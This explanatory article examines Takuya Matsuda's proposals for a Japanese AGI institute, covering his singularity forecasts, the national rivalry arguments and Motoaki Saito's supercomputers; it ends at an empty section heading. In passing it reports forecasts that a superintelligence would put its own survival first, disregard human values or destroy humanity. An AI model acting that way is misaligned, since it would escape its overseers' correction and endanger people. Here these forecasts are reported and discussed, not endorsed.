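# Takuya Matsuda's proposals for a Japanese national AGI strategy

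## Who is Takuya Matsuda, and what does he expect from AI?

Takuya Matsuda (born 1943) is a Japanese astrophysicist and professor emeritus at Kobe University who introduced many Japanese readers to the idea of the technological singularity in the 2010s. He uses the term for the time when an intelligence far above the human level appears and speeds up science and technology so much that no one can predict what follows. From about 2014 he argued that Japan must build such an intelligence itself or fall to the status of a developing country. He wanted a small institute of gifted young people to build it, and he counted on the engineer Motoaki Saito's supercomputers. He based the proposal on a forecast, most of which he took from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

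### From astrophysics to the singularity

Matsuda studied physics at Kyoto University and received his doctorate there in 1970. He taught in its aeronautical engineering department until 1992, when he became a professor of earth and planetary sciences at Kobe University, and he retired in 2006. CODE BLUE's *Takuya Matsuda*, the biography that accompanied his keynote at a computer-security conference in October 2015, gives these dates. His fields were cosmology, relativity, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. At the time of the keynote he was also president of Japan Skeptics, and he listed criticism of pseudoscience among his interests.

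Matsuda was cautious in his early writing on the singularity. In *技術的特異点* ("The technological singularity"), a two-page article for the Osaka Science Museum in July 2012, he presented the ideas as Kurzweil's extreme optimism and asked whether the future would look like that or like *The Terminator*. His book *The 2045 Problem* followed, in January 2013 according to his own slides, or in 2012 according to another report. It covers supercomputers, with examples that include astrophysics simulations, then brain-reading interfaces and job losses, and the last chapter discusses whether computers can save humankind. In 2014 he wrote for specialists, first in a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and then in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan.

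Since 2015 he has hosted the Singularity Salon, a series of public lectures, several of which the technology site WirelessWire reported on. At the eleventh, in late 2015, the AI researcher Satoshi Kurihara spoke about programs that could converse with the unspoken understanding of close friends. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN gave the twelfth, on general-purpose AI modelled on the whole brain and on the shortage of people who understand such designs. By April 2016 the Salon had reached its fifteenth lecture, in which Tatsuya Mima of Ritsumeikan University discussed how far medicine may go in enhancing the brain. The lectures took place about once a month, and these researchers spoke on narrower subjects than Matsuda's own.

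### What he means by AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI serves one purpose, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is far above the human level, but Matsuda's threshold for it has varied. The keynote abstract requires only that an AI surpass human intelligence by a wide margin. *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (Matsuda, 2014), the article for the Information Processing Society, requires that an AI's capacity exceed that of all humans combined.

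In *編集にあたって* ("From the editor"), which introduced the magazine issue that carried Matsuda's article, the computer scientist Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) gave a reason why crossing either line would change history. Most people have imagined machines cleverer than themselves, he wrote, but they tend to miss the next step, in which those machines do science. Problems that look hopeless to human researchers might then be solved within a few years, and scientific progress would speed up sharply. Tsukamoto considered this second step inevitable once the first is possible. That is too strong, since experiments and factories take time however clever the planner is, but the feedback from intelligence to technology distinguishes the singularity from ordinary progress in computing.

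Matsuda's early definitions also required consciousness. His 2014 conference paper treated AGI as the same thing as "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's term, which Matsuda explained as AI that is conscious. He proposed to check for consciousness with the Turing test, counting a machine as conscious if a person conversing with it, without seeing it, could not tell it from a human. By December 2017 he had separated AGI from consciousness. On a panel at the advertising company Dentsu, written up in *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (Inoue, Saito and colleagues, 2017; this Saito is the business adviser Kazunori Saito, not the engineer), he stressed that even a singularity from AI without consciousness would change the world. This revision makes his forecast easier to check, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, whereas anyone can see whether a machine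 does a job.

### Kurzweil's curve and Matsuda's dates

Kurzweil's argument begins with Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil holds that many technologies grow like this, by a constant factor in each period, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Such growth is hard to grasp intuitively. Jovan Reboredo, a teaching fellow of Singularity University in California, gave the Dentsu audience a standard illustration. Thirty steps of one metre cover 30 metres, but if each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps go round the Earth 26 times.

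Matsuda's 2012 article included two supporting charts. One plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy between 1900 and 2000, on a scale from one millionth to ten billion. Growth across that range amounts to about 53 doublings in a century, or one every 23 months. The other chart plots the time between successive major events since the early universe. The gaps shrink towards the present, and Matsuda extended the line to the middle of this century, when innovations would arrive minutes or seconds apart.

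The chart of computer prices and speeds is more trustworthy than the chart of "major events", because prices and speeds are matters of record, whereas somebody had to choose the events. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the gaps between events would shrink towards the present on almost any such list. The events chart also cannot be extrapolated to 2050, because its horizontal axis counts years before the present and has no place for future dates.

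In *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, Matsuda (2014) repeated the two dates Kurzweil had derived from his law, about 2029 for an AI that passes the Turing test and about 2045 for the singularity. (In 2012 Matsuda had reported Kurzweil's date for the Turing test as the mid-2020s.) He told readers not to take 2029 too strictly. He illustrated what to expect with the film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with a voice assistant that learns his character through conversation, and thought something like it was quite possible from about 2029 on. In the 2015 keynote he proposed the name "pre-singularity" for the period before 2045, and on his slides he tied it to the arrival of AGI in 2029.

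Sixteen years is a short time for the second stage if it requires matching all of humankind. Suppose one machine matches one person in 2029. To match nine billion people, Matsuda's lower figure for the world's population in mid-century, its capacity would have to double about 33 times by 2045, or once every six months. Moore's law gives a doubling every one or two years, so faster chips alone would not be enough. People could close the gap by building very many machines, or the machines could improve their own design, as in the feedback argument.

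In the October 2015 keynote, Matsuda differed from Kurzweil on timing, raising the possibility that the singularity would start in Japan in the 2020s, "much earlier than the year 2045", according to the CODE BLUE abstract. His hope depended on Saito. In a column written at about the same time for Univ Journal, a newspaper for high-school students, Matsuda expected Saito to finish a computer 100 times as powerful as Japan's K computer by 2020. Two years later he sounded less hopeful, telling the Dentsu panel that AGI was extremely difficult to achieve because somebody would first have to work out the "master algorithm", a general learning method modelled on the human cerebral cortex. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, on the same panel, expected the change from specialised to general AI around 2030.

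As of December 2026 no singularity has begun in Japan, and the 2020s have three years left. The date Matsuda borrowed for AGI, 2029, looks better. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. Hassabis runs a company that sells AI, so he is hardly a neutral judge. He also based his date on different evidence, namely the AI agents already in use and a growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. His view therefore lends some support to 2029 but little to Kurzweil's law.

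Matsuda may now expect the singularity sooner than he once forecast. Tohoku University's *Just 5 Years Left Before Human history’s Turning Point!?* (2025) announces a seminar he gave on 29 October 2025, and its subtitle describes the singularity as close at hand. Five years from that day is late 2030, but a lecture title that ends in "!?" is weak evidence of a revised forecast. The arguments behind his forecasts date from 2012 to 2017, and he may since have dropped some of them.

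### Three forms of superintelligence

Matsuda did not assume that a superintelligence would be a machine. In a 2015 talk he distinguished three forms:

- a machine that surpasses human beings by itself
- a human being with biologically enhanced intelligence
- a human being joined to a machine

He thought the third was the most likely. He argued along similar lines in his 2014 conference paper, writing that conscious AI was still some way off but people could already combine themselves with the AI they had. He called this intelligence amplification and considered it an old habit, since books store memory outside the head, and search engines and smartphones extend this further. He expected glasses or contact lenses to come next, laying information over the wearer's view and showing an assistant's avatar standing in front of the user like a secretary. He declared 2014 the first year of wearable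 computing.

Matsuda thought combining people and computers would be powerful because they have opposite strengths. Computers calculate and remember far better than people, but in 2014 he judged them poor at recognising patterns and at intuitive reasoning. He gave the example of chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997, but teams of humans and computers, he reported, had since become the strongest players. A later step in the same direction would be Kurzweil's nanobots, molecule-sized machines that would travel through the blood vessels and connect the brain to outside computers. In 2012, Matsuda described Kurzweil's prediction that by mid-century, amplified human intelligence would be more than a trillion times that of all people now living.

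As a forecast, amplification has the clear advantage of needing no breakthrough to get started. But this shows only that it would start first, not that it would reach superintelligence first. Amplification also depends on the human continuing to contribute something. Since 2014 computers have become good at recognising images and speech, and a human partner now adds little to a leading chess program. If machines keep improving at what people used to do better, the person will slow the pair down.

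Matsuda thought a purely machine AGI could be brought up like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which started out knowing nothing and learned from teachers. It would have a robot body or a simulated one, through which it could experience the world as a baby does. Existing AI already held plenty of facts, but it lacked a sense of beauty, feelings and values, which have no absolute standard. He supposed that values form in dialogue with parents, so it would matter who taught the AGI.

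### Work, leisure and danger

Matsuda thought people would feel AI's effects most directly through technological unemployment, John Maynard Keynes's term for jobs lost to machines. He counted two earlier waves, one during the Industrial Revolution, when weavers and farm workers lost their livelihoods, and one starting in the 1980s with industrial robots. He expected AI to bring a third, and this time office workers would lose their jobs too, along with drivers and manual workers. He cited a prediction that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s. Matsuda accepted the usual objection that earlier waves had created many new jobs, but he argued that the third would move too fast for people to learn the new trades.

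What happens to them depends on who gets the wealth. In his Univ Journal column he described the society he wanted: machines do the work slaves did in ancient Greece and Rome, and people live as the citizens did, with time for learning, sport and hobbies. He did not expect this to happen by itself. In the 2014 paper he observed that under present-day capitalism a few people capture the gains, and that reforming a social system is extremely hard. By 2017 he was retelling the historian Yuval Noah Harari's darker version, in which the rich merge with superintelligence and become something like gods, while everyone else becomes a class with no economic or political use.

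He also took physical danger seriously. The 2012 article ends with American military drones, which people still piloted at the time over Afghanistan and Pakistan. Matsuda reported research into drones that would decide for themselves when to fire, refuel automatically and perhaps stay in the air for months on nuclear power. He wrote that if such machines turned on people, there would be no way to resist them. In 2014 he compared the programme to Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*, and noted that nobody could guarantee that it would not malfunction. The same paper includes a forecast by Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, that humans will build "godlike machines" later this century and that the machines will destroy them.

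### Collapse by 2100, or a higher form

Despite these dangers, Matsuda wanted AI to advance faster, because he thought the world without a singularity was doomed as well. At the start of the 2014 conference paper, he traced the wealth of modern civilisation to fossil fuels and buried minerals. He argued that these will run short within decades, because China and India are growing quickly and the Earth is too small for their people to live as people do in rich countries. He dismissed the usual answer, a sustainable society on renewable energy, as a fantasy. In his view, the universe and human society are both dynamic systems with no static steady state, so a civilisation either flourishes or perishes.

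Matsuda saw two main possible outcomes. By the end of the 21st century, either industrial civilisation will have collapsed into what he called a new Stone Age, or humankind will have changed in kind and become "transcendent man". He mentioned extinction as a further possibility. The singularity is the border humanity would cross to reach the second outcome. The museum article of July 2012 had also begun with crowded populations and scarce resources, but there he introduced Kurzweil only as someone with a more optimistic view. The darker theme was in place by *The 2045 Problem*, whose last chapter has sections on the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, the predicted collapse of modern civilisation, and the choice between a shrinking society and a new Stone Age.

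The weak step in the argument is from "dynamic" to "no steady state". Many astrophysical systems stay much the same for long periods while energy flows through them, and a star like the Sun does so for billions of years. Sunlight will reach the Earth for as long, so whether a civilisation could live on it at a constant level depends on engineering and politics, and the two-page paper gives no figures on either. Still, the premise explains Matsuda's hurry. If resources run short within decades, people have to reach the singularity while industry can still build the computers for it.

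## Why does he say Japan must build superintelligence itself?

The fear of running out of resources explains why Matsuda wanted somebody to reach the singularity soon, but it does not explain why that should be Japan. For that he needed further premises, about rivalry between countries. Between 2014 and 2017 he relied on five:

1. Countries that joined the Industrial Revolution became rich and those that missed it became developing countries, and AI will divide the world again.
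2. The nation that monopolises the master algorithm will dominate the others.
3. Armies and companies want AI too much for anyone to stop it.
4. An AI takes on the values of whoever educates it, so a foreign superintelligence would hold foreign values.
5. Japan's rivals spend so much more that it will almost certainly lose unless it changes course.

### A second industrial revolution

In his 2015 Univ Journal column, Matsuda divided civilisation into matter, energy and information. Ancient and medieval states, he wrote, owed their rank to the materials they had. The Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago, was a revolution in energy, and the countries that succeeded in it are today's developed countries. He expected a second industrial revolution to sort countries in the same way.

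The economist Tomohiro Inoue came to a similar view from growth theory. As Inoue and colleagues recount, he said on the 2017 Dentsu panel that in today's economy every country eventually settles at a growth rate of around 2%, but that once general AI can do almost any job, growth would rise year after year, even if technology improved only at a constant pace. In a simple model of how this could happen, machines do all the work, so yearly output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the output per machine. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate sA − d. With s at 20%, d at 5% and A at 0.35, growth is 2% a year. Once better technology has doubled A, growth is 9%. Growth does not rise this way in an ordinary economy because there are too few workers to operate the extra machines.

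Inoue called the resulting gap between countries the "Second Great Divergence". His model supports Matsuda's claim about how much is at stake, but not his claim that Japan must invent the machines itself. A depends on which machines a country uses, regardless of who designed them, and Inoue himself spoke of the countries and companies that harness AI. A country that buys its machines abroad would also grow faster, though its payments to their owners would reduce the gain.

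### Black ships, Meiji reformers and Ming fleets

Matsuda based his idea of how the change would happen on Japanese history. In 1853 American warships, the "black ships", arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) and demanded that Japan open its ports. Fifteen years later the shogun's government had fallen, and the reformers of the Meiji Restoration, many of them young samurai, were running the country. In the column, Matsuda expected an economic crisis to be the next black ship. He wrote that shoguns and lords had been of little use in the turmoil of the 1860s, and he did not expect much from governments, bureaucrats and large companies this time either. He supposed that every age has people as able as the reformers but that peaceful ages hold them back. He therefore wanted to work with young people and planned to create an institute.

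He also drew a parallel with Ming China, which sent large fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century and then stopped the voyages. Europeans took over the sea routes, and China later fell far behind. This is a good warning against giving up a lead, but it fits the United States better than Japan, which had no lead in AI in 2015.

Meiji Japan is the closer case, and it counts against Matsuda's conclusion because the reformers caught up largely by importing technology. British engineers directed the construction of the first railway, which opened in 1872, and a French engineer equipped the silk mill at Tomioka with French machines the same year. Even in 1905, when the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, its battleships came from British yards. Japan didn't invent the steam engine, but it escaped the fate Matsuda describes by quickly learning to use other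 people's inventions, and later to make them.

British shipyards were willing to sell to Japan, and if they had refused, Japan could have tried French or German ones. Matsuda's case for building superintelligence in Japan is much stronger if AI will have a single owner who can refuse to sell it.

### Could one country own the master algorithm?

Matsuda told the Dentsu panel that a nation with a monopoly on the master algorithm would seize "global hegemony in politics, economics, and military affairs". He guessed that the company behind the algorithm would be worth more than 100 trillion yen. He called the competition for people who might find it "brain capitalism", and cited Google, which had spent 50 billion yen to get Demis Hassabis from DeepMind. Several technology companies have since been worth more than 100 trillion yen at the same time, so a valuation that high does not show that a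 company dominates the world.

A monopoly also requires that nobody else finds or copies the algorithm. In September 2015 Matsuda spoke at an event in Tokyo organised by the magazine WIRED, and two speakers who followed him wanted to make a monopoly impossible. According to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel hoped to build AGI as an open-source project like Linux. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who led a Japanese group working on brain-like AI, wanted an open community to develop it, because its effects on society would be too large for AI experts to think through alone. A learning method is harder to keep in one country than the computers that run it, because it is an idea.

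Koichi Takahashi, a speaker at Matsuda's Singularity Salon, later set out the alternatives more carefully in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), which describes four outcomes. In the "singleton" scenario, the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the "multipolar" scenario, this remains technically possible, but power politics or rivalry between the AIs prevents it. Matsuda's premise about hegemony holds in the singleton scenario. In a multipolar world, Japan could play suppliers off against each other, as the Meiji navy could have done.

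### Can anyone stop it, or slow it down?

Matsuda thought the military and commercial motives for AI were too strong for anyone to stop it. He cited American drones and combat robots, which he compared to Skynet, as evidence of the military motive, and spending by companies such as Google as evidence of the commercial one. If he was right, Japan could not make the world safer by staying out of AI development.

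In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

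The pause did not happen, which supports Matsuda's argument. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and no government made them all stop. Musk himself launched an AI company, xAI, in the same year, and it released its first model that November.

Matsuda considered only whether anyone could stop AI, but governments that cannot stop it might still slow it. A slowdown would give Japan more time to catch up, though international rules would also bind a Japanese project once it neared the frontier.

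### The "Yamato spirit"

Matsuda's argument about values comes from his 2014 conference paper and follows from his idea of bringing up an AI like a child. He wrote that an AI's factual knowledge will be the same whoever builds it, because facts are objective, but that values differ between peoples, countries and individuals. In his view, if Westerners educate a conscious AI, it will have Christian values, and if Chinese people educate it, it will put China at the centre of the world. He considered either outcome a disadvantage for Japan, so he thought the country might need a strong AI of its own with a "Yamato spirit".

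Yamato is an old name for Japan, and the phrase traditionally refers to the national character. Wartime propaganda turned it into a call for self-sacrifice. Matsuda did not define the phrase or list any values that a Japanese AI should have and a Western one would lack. He wrote only that the need "may" exist, and he was speaking to Japanese AI researchers, whose work would become important if it did. Reading the passage as a nationalist programme would be unfair.

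The part about upbringing is plausible, since developers already train models towards some behaviours and away from others. But in Matsuda's analogy, values come from education after birth, and the people who educate an AI need not be the people who invented it. A Japanese company could train a foreign learning system on Japanese material, provided the owner allowed it enough access. The argument is weaker still if the first superintelligence is a person joined to a machine, as Matsuda thought most likely, because a Japanese user would bring Japanese values to it.

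### What if nobody controls it?

Worrying about whose values an AI will learn assumes that it will keep the values people teach it. Matsuda knew that it might not. The Japanese title of his 2014 article for the Information Processing Society puns on two words pronounced *kyōi*, meaning "wonder" and "threat". Its abstract lists the possible dangers of superintelligence among its subjects, along with his own political opinion. The notice for one of his public talks, Kobe University's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also leaves open whether civilisation will enter a utopian or dystopian phase.

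In the conference paper, Matsuda presented the danger mostly through other people's forecasts, which ranged from hopeful to terrible. Kurzweil expects some people to upload their minds into computers and live forever in simulated worlds. De Garis's godlike machines, a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a person, might create a new universe after destroying humankind. Matsuda, a cosmologist, noted that some theories trace our universe to a fluctuation of the vacuum, so it should be possible in principle to make another with enough energy. The paper ends there, without proposing any safeguard.

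Three years later he told the Dentsu panel that people fear conscious AI like that in *Terminator*. An unconscious machine would be just as dangerous as a conscious one if it pursued a goal its makers had not intended, though he may be right about what the public fears.

Other Japanese researchers in his circle gave the problem more weight. Yuji Ichisugi, a co-founder of Yamakawa's group, spoke at the WIRED event about the risks of human-like AI. According to Dentsu-ho, he said that if people died out, AI would probably perish too, because artificial beings lack the resilience of living ones. He concluded that people must go on mastering AI. Yamakawa has since become much more pessimistic. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* he argues that a superintelligence will probably put its own survival first and disregard human values, and that people should study now how to live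 alongside it. If he is right, developing a superintelligence in Japan rather than abroad would not make it any safer for the country.

Matsuda could answer that the risk is worth taking because civilisation will collapse without a singularity. That is a reason for somebody to build a superintelligence, but not for several countries to race to build one, since a race would leave all of them less time to make it safe.

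### A hundred to one, or a thousand to one

Matsuda's best-known evidence that Japan was losing is a spending ratio, of which he gave two versions in autumn 2015. At the WIRED event, according to Dentsu-ho, he put research investment by the United States, Europe and Japan at 100:10:1 and concluded, "If this continues, Japan's defeat is certain". In the Univ Journal column, he gave 1000:100:1 for large American companies, Western governments and Japan.

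The English version of the column is a machine translation with garbled amounts, but the original amounts can be inferred from the ratios. Matsuda estimated that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM together spent about 1 trillion yen a year on superintelligence. Japan's figure was a thousandth of that, or 1 billion yen. The education ministry had just requested 10 billion yen, and he complained that the companies would still be ahead by 100 to 1. The column and the talk therefore agree if the talk's ratio already includes the ministry's request.

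The middle figure in Matsuda's 100:10:1 ratio is the weakest. For Western governments, he named the European Union's Human Brain Project, which he put at 160 billion yen over ten years, and the American BRAIN Initiative. The European share is only 16 billion yen a year, so "Europe" cannot be the 10. He was also comparing neuroscience with commercial AI, since the Human Brain Project set out to reproduce the brain on a supercomputer and the BRAIN Initiative to work out how the brain functions.

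He left out Japanese companies as well. Japan's Cabinet Office has a wider comparison, with company figures from 2013 to 2015, which includes them.

| Source | Who is compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Univ Journal | American companies : Western governments : Japan | 1000:100:1 |
| Dentsu-ho | United States : Europe : Japan | 100:10:1 |
| Cabinet Office | American IT companies : Japanese IT companies | about 18:1 |
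| Cabinet Office | American IT companies : Japanese government | about 560:1 |

The last two rows compare 5.59 trillion yen of research and development at the American companies with 305 billion at Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC, and with about 10 billion in Japanese government programmes for AI and related fields. The company figures cover far more than AI, and the government figure leaves out general grants to national research institutes, so none of these ratios exactly measures Japan's position in the race to AGI. But Japan was far behind on every one, and Matsuda's warning did not depend on whether the factor was 18 or 1,000.

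Neither of his ratios includes China. The companies he named in 2015 were all American, and the 2014 paper presents China as a fast-growing consumer of resources and a source of unwelcome values, but not as a technical competitor. By 2019, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese government body, had written in the preface to its *AI白書2019* ("AI White Paper 2019") that Japan lagged far behind both the United States and China.

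Matsuda's remedy, a small institute, is also in some tension with the ratio. Such an institute cannot win if the race depends on money, but if a few brilliant people can find the master algorithm, the ratio does not show that Japan must lose. He could reply that a company with enough money can hire brilliant people, and the 50 billion yen he quoted for DeepMind was five times the education ministry's whole request. But then a Japanese institute that made progress would have to stop Google from hiring its staff.

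### Build it, or learn to use it?

Both the Meiji example and Inoue's model suggest that Japan might do better to adopt AI than to invent it. The IPA took this position in its preface, writing that the future of a country or an industry depends on mastering the use of AI. It wanted staff who understood AI better, executives who would commit to it, and a public more willing to accept it.

Mickey Mikitani, founder and head of the internet company Rakuten, argued more bluntly in the Taipei Times in January 2026 that Japan should avoid "counterproductive notions of 'digital sovereignty'" and encourage its innovators to work with the leading American AI companies. Rakuten collaborates with such companies, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. Only half of Japanese companies use generative AI, he wrote, compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. He also called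 it critically important for Japan to produce global AI leaders of its own, and Rakuten has developed language models for Japanese language and culture. Unlike Matsuda, he thinks such leaders can grow out of partnerships with foreign companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a more general reason for putting adoption first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and argue that the pace of its effects depends less on laboratory inventions than on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, if Japan built the world's best AI but used it in only half its companies, it would gain less than a rival that used slightly weaker AI everywhere.

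Matsuda's best reply is that AI differs from a railway or a battleship in ways that favour whoever owns it. A company that offers AI over the internet can withdraw it overnight, whereas a locomotive keeps running after its maker falls out with the buyer. The owner may also take much of the profit. Inoue reminded the Dentsu panel that Microsoft dominated the personal-computer industry through Windows while the companies that made the machines earned little, and he feared the same for Japanese carmakers once AI runs the car. Finally, if AI can do research, its owner can use it to develop better AI in its own laboratories, without waiting for the rest of society to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that AI will escape human control in this way.

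Good AI that Japan can run itself could deal with the risk of withdrawal and some of the lost profit, even if that AI is not the best in the world. Japan would need to reach superintelligence first only if an early lead keeps growing, but by Matsuda's own figures the Americans already had the lead.

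## What did he propose, and what did it owe to Motoaki Saito's supercomputers?

Matsuda proposed that Japan catch up with the Americans by creating an autonomous institute of 10 to 30 people. On the slides for his October 2015 keynote he called them "petit geniuses", meaning highly gifted people who fall short of a historic genius. They would spend 15 years looking for the master algorithm, at 30 million yen per person a year. The computer to run it would come from Motoaki Saito, a doctor turned engineer whose company PEZY Computing designed processors for unusually energy-efficient supercomputers.

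### One fighter jet and one supercomputer

Ten people at this rate would cost 4.5 billion yen over 15 years, and thirty would cost 13.5 billion. Matsuda compared the sum to the price of one F-35 fighter. He budgeted another 25 billion yen for an exascale computer, which performs 10^18 operations a second, about 100 times as many as the K computer. The whole plan would therefore cost between 29.5 and 38.5 billion yen, or 2.0 to 2.6 billion a year. He estimated that the large American companies were spending 400 to 500 times as much.

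Matsuda thought Japan had the people he wanted to recruit. He seems to have estimated that one person in 10,000 is a "petit genius", or roughly 10,000 people in Japan, though the English version of his Univ Journal column garbles the numbers. He was already trying to bring some of them together through his lecture series.

The plan therefore relies on talent more than money. The best argument for it is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so there may be a learning method that achieves human intelligence without a warehouse of computers, and thirty people might be enough to find it. The plan fails if the method is easy to find or copy but expensive to use, because the richest company then wins anyway.

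Matsuda's plan would have less chance of succeeding now than in 2015. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. At 150 yen to the dollar, it would spend the cost of Matsuda's entire 15-year plan, including the supercomputer, in about half a day. Much of Alphabet's money goes on serving customers rather than on research, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Keeping staff would also be harder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each more than Matsuda budgeted for thirty people over 15 years.

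### Saito's case for faster computers

In his slides for a symposium in March 2017, Saito explained why he wanted exascale computers. He presented a group of small companies, with about 100 employees in total, that designed processors, memory, cooling systems and AI hardware. Their stated aim was to reach the pre-singularity and the singularity with Japanese technology. Saito, unlike Matsuda, used "pre-singularity" to mean a "social singularity", in which supercomputers help solve problems such as energy, food and disease.

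Saito expected this to happen through a loop between two machines. An AI engine 1,000 times faster than those of the time would find patterns in masses of data, then regularities among those patterns, and propose enormous numbers of hypotheses from them. A supercomputer would test each hypothesis in a simulation instead of a real experiment. Most would fail, and the rest would lead to theories too complex for people to construct. In 2016 Saito expected the loop to start in 2019. He thought the pre-singularity could come by 2025 and the singularity by 2030, 15 years ahead of Kurzweil's date.

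The loop could work well for engineering. Saito's example was a complete fusion reactor, which designers could model and improve on the computer before anyone built it. But he also hoped to verify a unified theory of all physical forces this way. A simulation can't do that, because it calculates what follows from the equations programmed into it, not whether those equations describe nature. Saito mentioned the 2015 detection of gravitational waves, which physicists could confirm only by building a very sensitive instrument.

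The main obstacle to an exascale computer was electricity. The K computer drew 12.7 megawatts, so a hundred of them would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Saito attacked the problem with processors that had many small, slow cores, and he immersed the circuit boards in liquid, which carries heat away better than air and lets the boards sit close together. His roadmap had four generations of processor:

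| Processor | Date | Cores | Trillion operations a second | Power for an exascale system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZY-SC | 2014 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 149 megawatts |
| PEZY-SC2 | 2017 | 2,048 | 4.1 | 67 megawatts |
| PEZY-SC3 | planned for 2018 | 8,096 | 21.8 | 25 megawatts |
| PEZY-SC4 | planned for 2020 | 16,192 | 52.5 | 17 megawatts |

Saito expected the efficiency of complete systems to rise from 6.7 to 60 billion operations a second per watt, and the last column follows from those figures. He said it was technically possible to pass one exaflops (10^18 operations a second) during 2018, and he wanted to be the first in the world to do it.

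### From 1,024 cores to 100 billion

Matsuda told his readers that Saito planned to follow exascale computing with a processor modelled on the brain. It would have 10^11 cores to imitate neurons and 10^14 connections to imitate synapses, and would fit into 6 to 8 litres. Matsuda estimated that it would be 10^7 to 10^10 times as capable as a human brain. At the upper end, one such machine would surpass everybody on Earth combined and so meet his stricter definition of superintelligence.

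Going from 1,024 cores to 10^11 is an increase of about 100 million times, or between 26 and 27 doublings. Saito's roadmap has four doublings in six years. At that pace, the brain-scale processor would arrive around 2054, later than Kurzweil's singularity. Cores of the planned kind also wouldn't fit into seven litres. At the density of the PEZY-SC4, 10^11 cores need about 4,600 square metres of silicon. Each layer would have to be about 1.5 micrometres thick, with no space for coolant or for wiring between the layers.

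Saito would have needed much simpler cores, and other engineers had already built some. Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017), in *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI* ("Human capital and brain-imitating AI"), surveyed chips that imitate neurons directly. IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses and used only 70 milliwatts. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons and 400,000 times as many synapses, but 100,000 such chips, enough to match the brain's neuron count, would draw only 7 kilowatts.

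The claimed capability is much less plausible than the number of cores. Matsuda's column bases that claim on speed, and the lower figure probably comes from comparing clock rates. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can switch about 10^9 times a second, a ratio of around 10^7. But TrueNorth used so little power partly because it ran at the speed of real neurons. A machine as energy-efficient as the brain that did the same work 10^7 times as fast would need 20 watts × 10^7, or 200 megawatts, in a box the size of a bucket. If it were 10^10 times as fast, it would need 200 gigawatts, about twice Japan's average electricity consumption.

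Speed is also a poor measure of intelligence. Saito himself wrote on a 2017 slide that making a mouse's brain 100 times faster would not raise its level of intelligence. Similarly, a processor with as many parts as a brain would do nothing a brain does until somebody worked out how to connect and train those parts.

### Software modelled on the cortex

Matsuda wanted young people to develop the software. According to Dentsu-ho, he told the audience at the WIRED event in September 2015 that he wanted them to write the master algorithm, while Saito would build the hardware.

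One candidate was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a theory of the cerebral cortex by the American engineer Jeff Hawkins and his company Numenta. Hawkins observes that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether it handles sight, sound or language. He infers that every part of it learns in the same way, by predicting what comes next.

An HTM program consists of columns of simulated cells. Each input activates a small share of the columns, typically about 2%, and which cell fires within a column depends on the inputs that came before. The same note in two melodies therefore activates the same columns but different cells. The active cells prime the cells that have usually fired after them. If the next input matches this prediction, the program strengthens the connections behind it. Otherwise, every cell in the activated columns fires, and the program starts to learn a new sequence.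 In the full theory, higher regions learn sequences of the patterns they receive from lower ones, so they come to represent longer and more abstract patterns.

This suited Matsuda's plan. If one procedure explains the whole cortex, a small group might find it, and a machine with more artificial cortex than a person could then be more intelligent. But dividing the work between programmers and hardware engineers had a practical weakness. Chuma and colleagues regretted that entirely separate groups were developing brain-like hardware such as TrueNorth and software such as HTM. Programmers who used TrueNorth still had to work close to the level of individual circuits. Matsuda's young programmers would have needed to work closely with Saito's engineers from the start, or risk writing software that ran badly on Saito's machine.

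Hiroshi Yamakawa's group planned to copy the brain more loosely, by building a separate machine-learning module for each brain region and copying only how the regions fit together. Yamakawa thought this required deep learning, which trains networks of many layers to find useful features in data by themselves. A team taking this approach could replace one module with a better method and keep the rest, whereas a team relying on HTM needed one theory of the cortex to be right.

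### The arrest, and exascale in Tennessee

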